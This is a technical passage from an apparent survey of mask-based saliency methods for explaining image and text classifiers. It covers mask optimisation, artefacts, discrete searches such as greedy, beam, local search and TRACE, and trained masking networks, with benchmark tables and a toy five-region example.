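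*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) modifies Extremal Perturbations so that a small neural network, trained from scratch for each image, generates the mask. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and a target area and outputs the mask value at that pixel. Training takes about three minutes per image. Networks trained from different initial weights sometimes produced plausible masks for the same photo that didn't overlap at all.

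Two such masks may both be right, like AB and CD, or one may be a local optimum, like E. Running the classifier once on each helps tell these cases apart. If both masks have the same area and reach the required score, the photo contains redundant evidence. If one does not reach that score, the search that found it has failed. Byra and Skibbe exploit the ambiguity by penalising overlap with earlier masks, which forces the search to find new ones. For a photo of a boat, this produced some masks on parts of the boat and others on the sky and the water.

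Their network also makes the mask change gradually as the target area grows. Extremal Perturbations restarts the optimisation for each area, so its mask can jump to a different part of the photo. Such a jump can be correct, even though gradual masks look more trustworthy. In the five-region model, for example, the best mask changes from E to AB or CD.

### Half-transparent masks

A finished mask can contain values such as 0.4. Stating which regions are sufficient requires rounding these values to 0 or 1, and the rounded mask may behave quite differently. Suppose a network recognises a fence at 30 percent of its normal contrast, but only if all ten regions of the photo are visible. A mask of 0.3 everywhere preserves the prediction, and its total of 3 incurs no larger a size penalty than keeping three whole regions. But no three regions are sufficient, and rounding the mask at 0.5 hides the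 entire photo.

In the multilinear relaxation, the loss is linear in each value, so rounding values one at a time to 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower loss, never makes the mask worse. For example, the tied mask from the fully kept start has A to D at 0.95. Moving A to 0 leaves the loss unchanged. B is then useless and also goes to 0, while C and D go to 1. The result is CD, one of the two best masks. Rounding all four values up at once would instead keep both faces, twice as many regions as necessary.

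There is no such guarantee for real networks, because a half-blurred photo is a new image whose score isn't an average of the scores for yes/no masks. An optimiser could estimate that average by drawing random yes/no masks at each step, but this would take many more model runs.

Most methods instead push the values towards 0 and 1. Extremal Perturbations does this with a sorting penalty. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which uses a trained network to produce the mask, notes that an optimiser can satisfy an ordinary sparsity penalty by dimming the whole mask. It therefore penalises masks whose values don't follow a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1.

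*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises a full-resolution mask by adjusting unrestricted numbers, which it converts to mask values between 0 and 1. It reports that the masks typically become nearly binary. If the conversion function flattens out at both ends, as the commonly used sigmoid does, mask values close to 0 or 1 have almost no gradient and rarely change again. Rounding then barely alters the mask, but early mistakes are hard to undo.

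With any of these methods, one run on the rounded mask shows whether it still preserves the prediction.

### Masks that draw edges

An optimiser that can freely set the mask value at every pixel can create shapes that are not in the photo. Suppose a patch of sky has brightness 0.8 and the replacement is a grey of 0.4. A mask that alternates between 1 and 0 produces stripes on the sky, and other patterns produce other shapes. The optimiser keeps any pattern that moves the score in the right direction, whether or not the photo contains anything like it.

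Fong and Vedaldi found such artefacts in 2017. One mask for a photo of a cup added intricate swirls along the rim. Another, meant to stop the classifier from recognising a pole, left the pole unchanged and put sharp shapes in the sky. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise caused more artefacts than blurring them, because it creates stronger contrasts.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect by removing the safeguards from I-GOS one at a time. These are the scores for full-resolution masks on VGG19:

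| Version of I-GOS | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| Without added noise in the image | 0.056 | 0.419 |

Without the smoothness penalty, the masks became slightly better at destroying the prediction but much worse at marking evidence that could restore it, so a more successful search produced a less informative map. In a photo of a daddy longlegs, the version without noise seemed to lower the score just by breaking each leg in a few places, and revealing only those fragments wouldn't show the classifier a leg.

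Removing the noise made little difference at 28 by 28, because a mask that coarse can't form fine patterns anyway. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) proposes a new objective and penalties that allow more detailed masks than Meaningful Perturbations, and extends the approach to text. It describes the same problem, that optimisation quickly leads to inputs unlike the training data, where a network's behaviour is unpredictable. More detail gives the optimiser more ways to produce such inputs, so a detailed mask needs a separate test for artefacts.

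Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, propose one. Their hallucination score counts the edge pixels in the masked image that aren't edge pixels in the original:

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\text{Edges}(\text{explanation}) \setminus \text{Edges}(\text{image})\big)}{\#\,\text{Edges}(\text{image})}.$$

A score of 0.2 means the new edges amount to 20 percent of the edges in the photo. In one example, an unsmoothed pixel mask for a photo of a barn created a second, artificial barn.

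### Smooth masks and fine detail

Smoothness prevents most of these drawings, but it also limits what a mask can separate. If a child is playing a harp, a smooth mask has to keep or hide the strings and the child behind them together. The map then can't show whether the classifier needs the child, the harp or both.

ShearletX, proposed by Kolek and colleagues, masks an image's shearlet transform instead of its pixels. The transform writes the image as a sum of many small wave patterns, each with its own position, size and direction. The mask sets the strength of each pattern anywhere from zero to its original value, and is optimised to preserve the class probability with few patterns and little remaining brightness. Patterns in the same place can have different mask values. In an image of a harp and a child, the method could therefore keep the harp's strings and remove the child, and the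 classifier still recognised the harp.

The test compared ShearletX with unsmoothed pixel masks and with the smooth masks of Extremal Perturbations, which covered 20 percent of the image, on 500 ImageNet photos classified by ResNet-18. The unsmoothed masks had extremely high hallucination scores, and the smooth masks scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unsmoothed masks.

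Kolek and colleagues also scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it preserved by the share of the image's information it kept. ShearletX scored higher than the smooth masks on all three versions of this ratio, but the unsmoothed pixel masks scored highest on the version that measures information by entropy. Masks full of artefacts can therefore score highly on the ratio, so a second score is needed to rule them out.

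They also prove that masking shearlet patterns can't create new edges. They treat an image as a continuous function and an edge as a position together with a direction. Where the image has no edge in some direction, the strength of the matching patterns falls towards zero faster than any power of their size as they get smaller. Multiplying by mask values that stay within fixed limits can't slow that fall, so no edge appears.

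The theorem does not strictly apply to digital photos, because they have a smallest pattern size and "ever smaller patterns" has no exact meaning for them. Kolek and colleagues rely on their experiments for that case. The theorem also describes the picture shown to the user, in which the hidden patterns are missing, whereas the classifier sees random noise in their place during the search.

The theorem also doesn't prevent the optimiser from forming a new shape out of existing edges. When a classifier mistook some clothes hangers for a crab, the ShearletX picture showed a crab-like figure. Kolek and colleagues interpret this figure as what the classifier detected. They may be right, but an optimiser that can erase any edge might also produce a crab shape from hangers that the classifier misclassified for some other reason. The hallucination score wouldn't detect this, because every remaining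 edge comes from the original photo. ShearletX is also slower than the smooth masks, taking 54 seconds per photo against 12 on a small classifier.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the mask further, by optimising a single closed curve. The curve has a movable centre and a radius that varies smoothly with direction, so it can't produce stripes across the sky. It has $2K + 3$ parameters, so with $K = 5$ the optimiser adjusts 13 numbers instead of 784.

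In the test Karimzadeh and colleagues show, nine starting positions spread over a photo all led to the same object. That is better than the random starts of Meaningful Perturbations, but they note that starts closer to the evidence are less prone to local optima, especially if the object has an irregular shape. They scored faithfulness on 100 ImageNet photos by removing the highlighted areas (higher is better). On ResNet-50, the contours scored 0.050, below the 0.091 of the smooth masks. On DINO, a network that learned from unlabelled images, the contours scored 0.045 and the smooth masks −0.052.

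The simple shape creates its own errors. The curves capture elongated objects badly, even when the method uses several at once. A single curve also can't mark two separate places without covering everything between them. In the photo of the two dogs, the smallest deletion hides half of each face, so one curve around both halves would also cover whatever lies between the dogs. Two curves could mark the halves separately, but the user has to choose the number of curves before knowing how many regions contain the evidence.

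## Searching region by region

Discrete search methods try only binary masks, so they never have to round a partly transparent one. They also don't need gradients, because they run the model on a mask and use the score to choose which mask to try next.

### Adding the best region at each step

Greedy addition starts with every region hidden. It tests each region alone and keeps the one with the highest score, then tests each remaining region together with the first, and continues until the whole image is visible. It ranks the regions by the order in which it added them. For 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + ... + 1 = 2,080 masks. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of masks.

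Greedy methods for images often use the hybrid objective described earlier, the score inside the mask minus the score outside it, plus the constant $f(x)$:

$$F(S) = f(x_S) + f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus S}).$$

Each mask then needs two runs of the model, or about 4,160 for 64 regions.

In the five-region model, greedy addition takes E first. No second region raises the score, so with two regions the search ends at 0.3, although the pairs AB and CD each score 1. It reaches 1 with a third region but never drops E.

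This mistake has little effect on the insertion score, the usual measure of faithfulness. If greedy search uses only $f(x_S)$ and breaks ties alphabetically, it ranks the regions E, A, B, C, D and gets an insertion score of 0.62. The best possible ranking starts with A and B and gets 0.70. The greedy ranking's insertion score, which covers masks of every size, is only 11 percent lower, but its output is 70 percent lower at the mask size where the choice matters most.

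### When greedy search is guaranteed to do well

A classical theorem gives greedy addition a guarantee for scores that start at 0, never fall when a region is added, and have diminishing returns (submodularity). Under these conditions, the first $k$ regions reach at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

of the best score that any $k$ regions can achieve.

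The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best one. Adding all $k$ regions of the best set would close the gap. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding these regions separately sum to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one region closes at least $1/k$ of the gap alone. Greedy search picks a region that does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap.

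For two regions the bound is 75 percent, but greedy search reaches only 30 percent in the five-region model. The argument for the bound fails at the first step because A and B together would close the gap of 1, but neither closes any of it alone. Even where the guarantee applies, it is weak. If the best eight regions give a classifier a confidence of 0.95, eight regions chosen greedily are guaranteed to give only 0.62.

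The guarantee applies even less to the two-sided score $F$. Gu and colleagues, who developed the faster greedy search PhaseWin, prove that $F$ can have diminishing returns only if the regions don't interact at all. This is because $F(S) + F(N \setminus S)$ is the same for every $S$, so a region adds as much to an empty mask as it does when everything else is already visible. If $F$ has diminishing returns, the region's other gains must lie between these two, so it always adds the same amount. The best set could then be found by sorting the regions by how much they add.

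The gains recorded during a greedy search also provide a test for diminishing returns, without running the model again. If returns diminish, no step can gain more than the one before it. The five-region model fails this test, with gains of 0.3, 0 and 0.7. Florence-2 also fails, since its curve accelerates as described earlier, and so does Grounding DINO at a few steps. Gu and colleagues instead conclude that greedy search works well in practice because the insertion score rewards early gains and greedy search takes the largest gain available at each step.

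### Starting from the full image

The method Sufficient Input Subsets works in the other direction. It starts with every region visible and repeatedly hides the one whose removal lowers the score least, until all are hidden. It then restores the regions in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold.

This method finds a correct answer in the five-region model. Hiding any one region leaves the score at 1, so suppose it hides A first. Hiding C or D next would break the only complete pair, so it hides B and E and is left with CD. It can then set CD aside and repeat the search on the other three regions, which gives AB. Its output contains both faces, whereas a single best mask would leave one out.

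Backward elimination fails on other models. Suppose the output is 1 if B, C and D are all visible, 0.95 if A is visible but at least one of the others is missing, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, A alone is enough, and greedy addition would find it in the first step. Backward elimination hides A first, because hiding A from the full image doesn't change the output, while hiding any other region lowers it by 0.05. It ends with B, C and D, an irreducible set three times as large as necessary.

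A search that starts from the full image faces a further difficulty with real classifiers, because hiding a small region barely changes a probability close to 1. Halmazňa (2026), in *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností*, therefore scores masks by the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, a change of only 0.0009, the log-odds fall by 2.3.

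### Keeping several candidates

Beam search is greedy addition that keeps several masks instead of one. At each step, it tries adding each remaining region to every mask in the beam, then keeps the best few results. With a beam of two masks, it solves the five-region model. The first step keeps E and one of the others, say A, and the second step tests AB. The search tests 12 masks to find this pair.

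Two places are not enough if each face consists of three regions and the model needs all three. The six pairs that contain E then score 0.3, and all other pairs score 0. A beam with fewer than seven places keeps only pairs that contain E, so every three-region mask it tests also contains E and scores 0.3.

Anchors uses beam search to find a set of features that almost always preserves the prediction when the other features vary at random. Each candidate's score is a probability, so estimating it takes many runs of the model. Anchors treats the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, giving more runs to the candidates that are hardest to separate and few to those that are clearly worse.

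Halmazňa uses bandit rules for images. The search grows a connected group of superpixels, and one of its rules chooses the extension $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar x_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar x_a$ is the average result of trying $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. The second term grows for neglected options, so an early bad result doesn't exclude a region for good. Halmazňa reports the highest insertion score among the black-box methods compared on ImageNet-S, a set of natural photos.

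Requiring the mask to be one connected region makes it easier to read and removes most masks from the search. But, like requiring a single closed curve, it excludes correct answers that lie in two separate places.

### Swapping regions

Unlike greedy addition, local search can remove a region it has already kept. It starts from a complete mask of the required size, tries exchanging one kept region for a hidden one, and moves to the new mask only if the score improves. If it starts from A and E in the five-region model, replacing E with B raises the score from 0.3 to 1. Every pair of regions in this model is either one of the two best pairs or a single swap away from one.

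Hase and colleagues introduced a version for text classifiers called Parallel Local Search. It runs ten searches, each starting from a random mask, and divides the budget equally among them. The searches share a list of masks already tested, so no mask is tested twice. If every mask one swap away is already on the list, a search takes further random steps until it reaches a new one.

Local search can still get stuck. If each face has three regions, a mask with E and one region from each face scores 0.3, and no single swap improves it. Large inputs also limit the search. A mask that keeps 8 of 64 regions has 8 × 56 = 448 neighbours, so a search with 100 runs tests fewer than a quarter of them, even if it never moves to another mask.

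### Comparing searches at equal cost

Hase and colleagues (2021) compared eight methods on text classifiers, giving each the same budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation at each mask size. They fine-tuned ten copies of the language model BERT-Base on each dataset and explained 500 texts. They averaged sufficiency over masks that keep 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, and comprehensiveness over masks that remove those shares.

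Random search, the baseline, draws masks of the right size at random and returns the best. Gradient search adjusts a probability for each word by gradient descent but runs the model only on yes/no masks drawn from those probabilities. Taylor search is a beam search that uses gradients to predict which swap will help most. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget on LIME, then tests masks in the order LIME's linear formula ranks them. Integrated Gradients averages gradients between a blank text and the real one.

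The table shows comprehensiveness for the ordinary models, in percentage points of lost confidence (higher is better).

| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 34.0 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 17.8 | 15.5 |
| Anchors | 55.7 | 29.9 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 24.5 |
| Gradient search | 53.2 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Taylor search | 73.2 | 46.3 | 42.0 | 24.5 | 30.8 |
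| LIME | 82.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| Ordered search | 87.8 | 51.6 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| Random search | 87.4 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| Parallel Local Search | 88.0 | 72.8 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 40.0 |

Only Parallel Local Search consistently beat random search. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, its masks lowered the model's confidence by 17 points more than the best random masks did. The gradient-guided searches did worse than random search on every dataset in the table. Anchors did too, but partly because it optimises a different objective.

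Hase and colleagues compared LIME with random search on each of the five datasets, using both ordinary models and models also trained on masked texts. Random search did better on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten.

An artificial case suggests why. Suppose ten words in a text of 100 each contribute a tenth of the model's confidence, and the task is to remove ten words. A random set contains one of the important words on average, and the best of 1,000 random sets typically contains four or five. LIME's linear formula fits such a model exactly. A local search with 100 runs finds five or six of the important words on average, and the best of ten such searches finds somewhat more. Random search often finds sufficient sets more easily, because many different small sets preserve the prediction when evidence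 is redundant.

The same case shows why local search needs a reasonable budget. With 250 runs, each of the ten searches gets 25 steps and gathers about three important words, while the best of 250 random sets has about four. When Hase and colleagues cut the budget to 250, local search fell below random search on comprehensiveness for FEVER (25.8 against 29.1) and MultiRC (28.4 against 32.3), although most such differences were within the margin of error. Local search still did better on Evidence Inference, whose texts are even longer, so text length doesn't fully explain the results.

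Gradient search's poor result raises doubts about the previous section's methods, but only indirectly, because words have no equivalent of the smooth masks that help on images. Hase and colleagues also tuned gradient search for sufficiency, which may have hurt its comprehensiveness. But even on sufficiency, it scored 5.1 on BoolQ, compared with −0.6 for random search and −1.2 for local search (lower is better).

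### Checking against the true optimum

Hase and colleagues also tried every mask for the 500 shortest sentences in the test set of SST-2, a collection of film reviews, so search error can be measured directly.

| Method on short film reviews | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 56.29 |
| Parallel Local Search | −0.91 | 56.28 |
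| Ordered search | −0.91 | 56.24 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 56.11 |
| LIME | 1.98 | 52.42 |
| Taylor search | 0.09 | 45.65 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 30.03 |

Three of the searches were almost perfect, but the test was easy. A ten-word sentence has at most 252 masks of any one size, so 1,000 random draws cover nearly all of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how close the same searches come to the best masks on a 300-word text. On FEVER, local search was still improving when its 1,000 runs ended, so it had not yet found the best masks.

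The other methods' errors are more informative, because they occurred even though the budget was large enough to test every mask. LIME lost almost 3 points of sufficiency and 4 of comprehensiveness on average. It scores each word separately and takes the top few, so it misses combinations of words that work better together.

A perfect search can also return something that looks wrong. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so the smallest sufficient set is one digit, although De Cao and colleagues' evidence indicated that the model counts all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, and that anyone who wants to know which digits the model uses must define "uses" and search for that instead. Their reply is convincing,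 and it means a better search improves a map only if the objective matches the reader's question.

### Greedy search with fewer runs

Much of the recent work on images aims to reduce the computation that greedy addition needs. PhaseWin does this by testing all the remaining regions only at the start of each phase. It shortlists regions whose gain is a large enough share of the best region's gain, leaves those in the middle for the next phase, and discards the weakest. Within a phase, it retests only regions near the top of the shortlist, and it starts a new phase when their gains become too small.

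On correctly classified ImageNet photos, the savings and losses were:

| Classifier | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, PhaseWin | Runs, greedy | Runs, PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 1,736 | 872 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.653 | 0.598 | 1,737 | 951 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.793 | 0.767 | 1,744 | 908 |

PhaseWin kept 95 percent of greedy search's insertion score on average, with 52 percent of the runs. It kept less on misclassified photos, whose maps are the most useful for debugging a classifier. It kept 93 percent when the map explained the wrong class that the model chose, and 87 percent when it explained the correct class that the model missed.

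Gu and colleagues prove that PhaseWin approaches the 63 percent guarantee if the regions form blocks of related content, a single region can supply nearly all of its block's evidence, and the blocks have diminishing returns. The five-region model doesn't meet these conditions, because half a face supplies no evidence.

PhaseWin sometimes found better rankings than greedy search, which it approximates. When Grounding DINO located the wrong object, PhaseWin's average insertion score was 0.505, against 0.498 for greedy search, with less than a third of the runs. For objects that the detector missed in COCO photos, the scores were 0.216 and 0.210. The differences are small, but PhaseWin could not have scored higher if the greedy rankings had been optimal for insertion.

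### Sampling whole masks

TRACE looks for a good mask of fixed size without building it up region by region. Gu and colleagues based it on the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and shifts the sampling towards the best of them. For 8 of 64 regions, it works as follows:

1. Give every region the same weight.
2. Draw 32 masks of eight regions, choosing regions with higher weights more often, and run the model on each mask.
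3. Select the seven masks with the highest scores.
4. Raise the weights of regions that are common in these seven and lower the others.
5. Repeat until there have been five rounds, and return the best mask from any of them.

This takes at most 160 runs. Because TRACE scores the eight regions together, it can reward a pair whose members are useless alone. Its weakness is that it learns from only seven masks per round. In the first round, an irrelevant region has a 39 percent chance of appearing in none of them, and the chance is nearly the same for a region that is essential only in a rare combination. With the default settings, a region that appears in none of the seven masks keeps about 3 percent of its starting weight, while a region that appears in one keeps 28 percent. Later rounds can restore the weight, but only if the region appears in a good mask.

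TRACE can also provide a starting point for greedy search. It orders the eight regions by greedy addition and keeps the first few that together reach 80 percent of the mask's score. Greedy search then ranks everything else. On correctly classified photos with CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised the average insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 and used fewer runs than greedy search alone.

A smaller experiment on 100 of these photos tested whether the quality of the starting mask was responsible. Plain greedy search scored 0.839, and TRACE followed by greedy search scored 0.872. Starting from eight random regions lowered the score to about 0.826, so just skipping the first greedy steps doesn't help. Starting from a continuous mask, optimised for 25 steps and then rounded, lowered it to between 0.812 and 0.821. CoPAIR, which starts from grouped superpixels, reached 0.865.

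The best eight regions also aren't just the best four plus four more. Only 43 percent of the top four regions in TRACE's eight-region masks also appeared in its four-region masks. This fits the earlier point that a single ranking can't be right at every size. But some of the difference may be due to chance, because the sampling is random and two runs at the same size could also select different regions.

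### Using a single mask to correct an answer

Gu and colleagues also tested TRACE's masks without any ranking, on two vision-language models that had given wrong answers about which objects a picture contained. They searched for ten regions that made the correct answer most probable, then had each model answer again with only those regions visible.

| Method | Masks tried as a correction | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, corrected | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, corrected |
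|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | One | 255 of 270 (94%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| CoPAIR | One | 228 of 270 (84%) | 248 of 300 (83%) |
| Greedy search | Every step of the ranking | 268 of 270 (99%) | 298 of 300 (99%) |
| IGOS++ | Every step of the ranking | 196 of 270 (73%) | 211 of 300 (70%) |

TRACE needed about 165 runs per picture, compared with more than 4,000 for greedy search. Greedy search corrected more answers, but it had many chances per picture, since a success at any step counted.

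TRACE's search has to know the correct answer in advance, so these rates don't show that it can remove hallucinations from a model in use. They are also hard to interpret as evidence of faithfulness. If the model wrongly says that a picture contains a chair, hiding 54 of the 64 regions may change the answer to "no", whichever regions remain. Testing random ten-region masks would show how much of the 94 and 96 percent depends on choosing the right regions.

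### Better insertion, worse deletion

The improved starting points helped insertion more than they helped the maps overall. The next table gives the scores on correctly classified photos. The figures for CLIP ViT-L/14 come from the 100-photo experiment.

| Classifier | Search | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Greedy | 0.839 | 0.108 | 0.731 |
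| | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.865 | 0.124 | 0.741 |
| | TRACE, then greedy | 0.872 | 0.120 | 0.752 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.622 |
| | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.629 |
| | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.613 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.711 |
| | CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.694 |
| | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.706 |

Deletion became worse in all six comparisons. A likely reason is that the searches had different objectives. TRACE and CoPAIR scored a mask only by what it kept. Greedy search alone used about 4,100 runs, twice the number of masks it tested, which implies that it also scored what each mask hid.

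The five-region model shows the same trade-off. Greedy search that scores only what a mask keeps produces the ranking E, A, B, C, D, with an insertion score of 0.62 and a deletion score of 0.70. With the two-sided score, the third region is C instead of B, because hiding A and C breaks both faces. The insertion score falls to 0.48, but the deletion score improves to 0.50.

The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, because insertion minus deletion is roughly greedy search's objective averaged over all mask sizes. By this measure, TRACE improved on greedy search for CLIP ViT-L/14 and CoPAIR did for both CLIP models, but neither did for ResNet-101. TRACE's higher insertion score on ResNet-101 shows that the greedy rankings were not the best for insertion, but it isn't evidence that greedy search missed better rankings under its own objective. For both vision-language models, TRACE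 followed by greedy search slightly improved insertion and deletion on one of the two question sets.

### How far the best known masks are from the best

As with the other two classifiers, TRACE's improvement on CLIP ViT-L/14 gives only a lower limit on greedy search's error. Greedy search's rankings fell short of the best possible insertion score by at least 0.025 on average. The only certain upper limit comes from the score's maximum of 1, so TRACE's own rankings could be anywhere from 0 to 0.132 below the best.

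Doubling TRACE's sample from 32 to 64 masks per round raised the insertion score only from 0.872 to 0.873 in the 100-photo experiment. This small gain could mean that the search came close to the optimum, or that its weights settled on the same good but suboptimal masks each time.

Gu and colleagues calculate how likely TRACE is to find a mask with at least 80 percent of the best score. If one random mask in 200 is that good, 160 random masks have a 55 percent chance of including one, and a plausible gain from reweighting raises this to 88 percent. But nobody knows how common such masks are. If they are one in a million, the same calculation gives a chance of less than 0.1 percent.

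An exhaustive test like the one on short film reviews is also feasible for photos divided into a few regions. An image cut into 16 regions has 65,536 possible masks, and a computer running the model 1,000 times a second could try them all in about 66 seconds. Comparing greedy search and TRACE with the true optimum on a few hundred such images would directly measure their search error, at least for regions that large.

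## Training a network to produce the mask

Most of the searches described so far start over for each photo. A masking network, or masker, instead searches during training. It tries masks on a large set of photos, learns from the masks' scores, and can then produce a mask for a new photo in a single pass.

### One pass instead of a search

The masker that Dabkowski and Gal introduced in 2017 learns to minimise

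$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{mean}(m) - \log f(x_m) + \lambda_3\, f(x_{1-m})^{\lambda_4}.$$

TV is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so the first term favours smooth masks. The second favours small ones. The third term is for the preservation game, and the last is for the deletion game and penalises any probability the class still has after deletion. With the paper's settings of $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, a leftover probability of 0.01 adds 1.26 to the loss. Without the exponent it would add only 0.05, and training would do little to make the masker remove the last traces of evidence.

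Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masker for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet photos. A trained masker processes more than 100 photos a second. Computing the loss takes two classifier runs per photo, so one pass through the training photos takes 500,000 runs, about as many as optimising individual masks for 1,700 photos at 300 steps each.

When they always gave the masker the correct class, it ignored that input and marked the dominant object. They therefore gave it a false class 30 percent of the time and, in those cases, rewarded it only for leaving the mask empty. They also varied the replacement, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half, so that the masker could not tailor its masks to one type of replacement.

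Training lowers the average loss over many photos, which doesn't guarantee a good mask for any particular one. If the masker's output for a single photo were optimised further, the improvement in loss would give a lower limit on the masker's search error for that photo.

Once trained, a masker also no longer runs the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal's maskers use a ResNet-50 network with fixed weights to extract features from the photo, even if the classifier to explain is AlexNet. If AlexNet responds unusually to one photo, the masker can't detect this and marks whatever mattered to AlexNet in similar training photos. Dabkowski and Gal consider this an advantage, because masks optimised for one image overfit to it instead of capturing the classifier's general behaviour. But a saliency map is meant to explain one prediction, and the general behaviour may not apply to it.

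### Simpler maskers and their sanity checks

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reduced the masker to two layers that take the classifier's internal activations as input. The masker is not given the class. The paper's best loss rewards masks for which the classifier labels the kept part of the image correctly and, on the rest, spreads its probability evenly over all classes (high entropy).

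Phang and colleagues trained one version of their masking network against a fixed classifier and another against a pool of 30 saved copies of a classifier that kept training on masked photos. On held-out photos, the pool version had a localization error of 33.2 percent, compared with 36.1 percent for the other. But the researchers point out that the pool version is trained to find regions that any classifier could use, so it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. Its lower error is therefore not evidence that its masks are more faithful to a given classifier.

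They also used a metric from Dabkowski and Gal that crops the photo to the marked area and combines the size of the crop with the classifier's confidence in it (lower is better). The fixed version did better, scoring 0.04 against 0.11. But keeping the middle half of every photo scored −0.09, better than every masker they tested on these photos, so a good score on this metric isn't much evidence of faithfulness either.

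Both versions passed three sanity checks:

- When Phang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training photos and trained new classifiers on the result, accuracy fell steeply. This test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".
- When they randomised more and more of the classifier's layers, the maps became less and less similar to the original ones.
- When they trained a classifier on shuffled labels, its maps had almost nothing in common with those of the normal classifier. The average structural similarity was 0.001 for the fixed version and 0.022 for the pool version.

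These checks rule out maps that ignore the classifier, such as the output of a simple edge detector, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness. The masker takes the classifier's activations as input, so scrambling them would change the output of almost any masker, faithful or not. ROAR shows that new classifiers trained without the marked pixels are less accurate, but the original classifier may have used different pixels.

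Training a masker can also require little data. With ten photos per class, the pool version's localisation error on ImageNet's validation photos was 38.5 percent, compared with 35.8 percent after full training.

### Signalling the label through the mask

If the classifier is fixed, a masker has to find pixels that this classifier already responds to. Some methods instead train the masker together with a second network, the predictor, which learns to predict the label from the masked input. The two networks can then develop a code in which the masker's choice of pixels signals the label to the predictor.

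Suppose every photo shows a cat or a dog, with blank sky in both upper corners. The masker recognises the animal, then keeps the left corner for a cat and the right corner for a dog. The predictor learns that a visible left corner means "cat". The predictor is always right and the masks are tiny, but the masks show only sky, which contains no evidence about the animal.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this behaviour in L2X, which trains both networks together. When they limited L2X to one pixel per image, its predictor identified 96.0 percent of handwritten digits correctly. They then gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, which had learned to classify digits from randomly masked images. Because random masks don't depend on the digit, EVAL-X couldn't have learned to use a mask's shape as a code. It identified 11.4 percent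 of the digits correctly, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

The training objective encourages such codes. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution keeps at most one pixel if the image fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and every kept pixel incurs a penalty. A 28 by 28 image has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel. It has 307,721 that keep at most two, enough to signal the predictor's confidence as well as the digit.

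Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks and the masker against that predictor. They compared it with L2X, an earlier joint method called INVASE, and BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

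Not all of these gaps come from codes. INVASE seemed to optimise poorly and kept similar pixels whatever the digit.

On chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart fell from 75 to 54 percent with the independent evaluator, and guessing would get about 50 percent. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08.

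### Masks that leave out the deciding region

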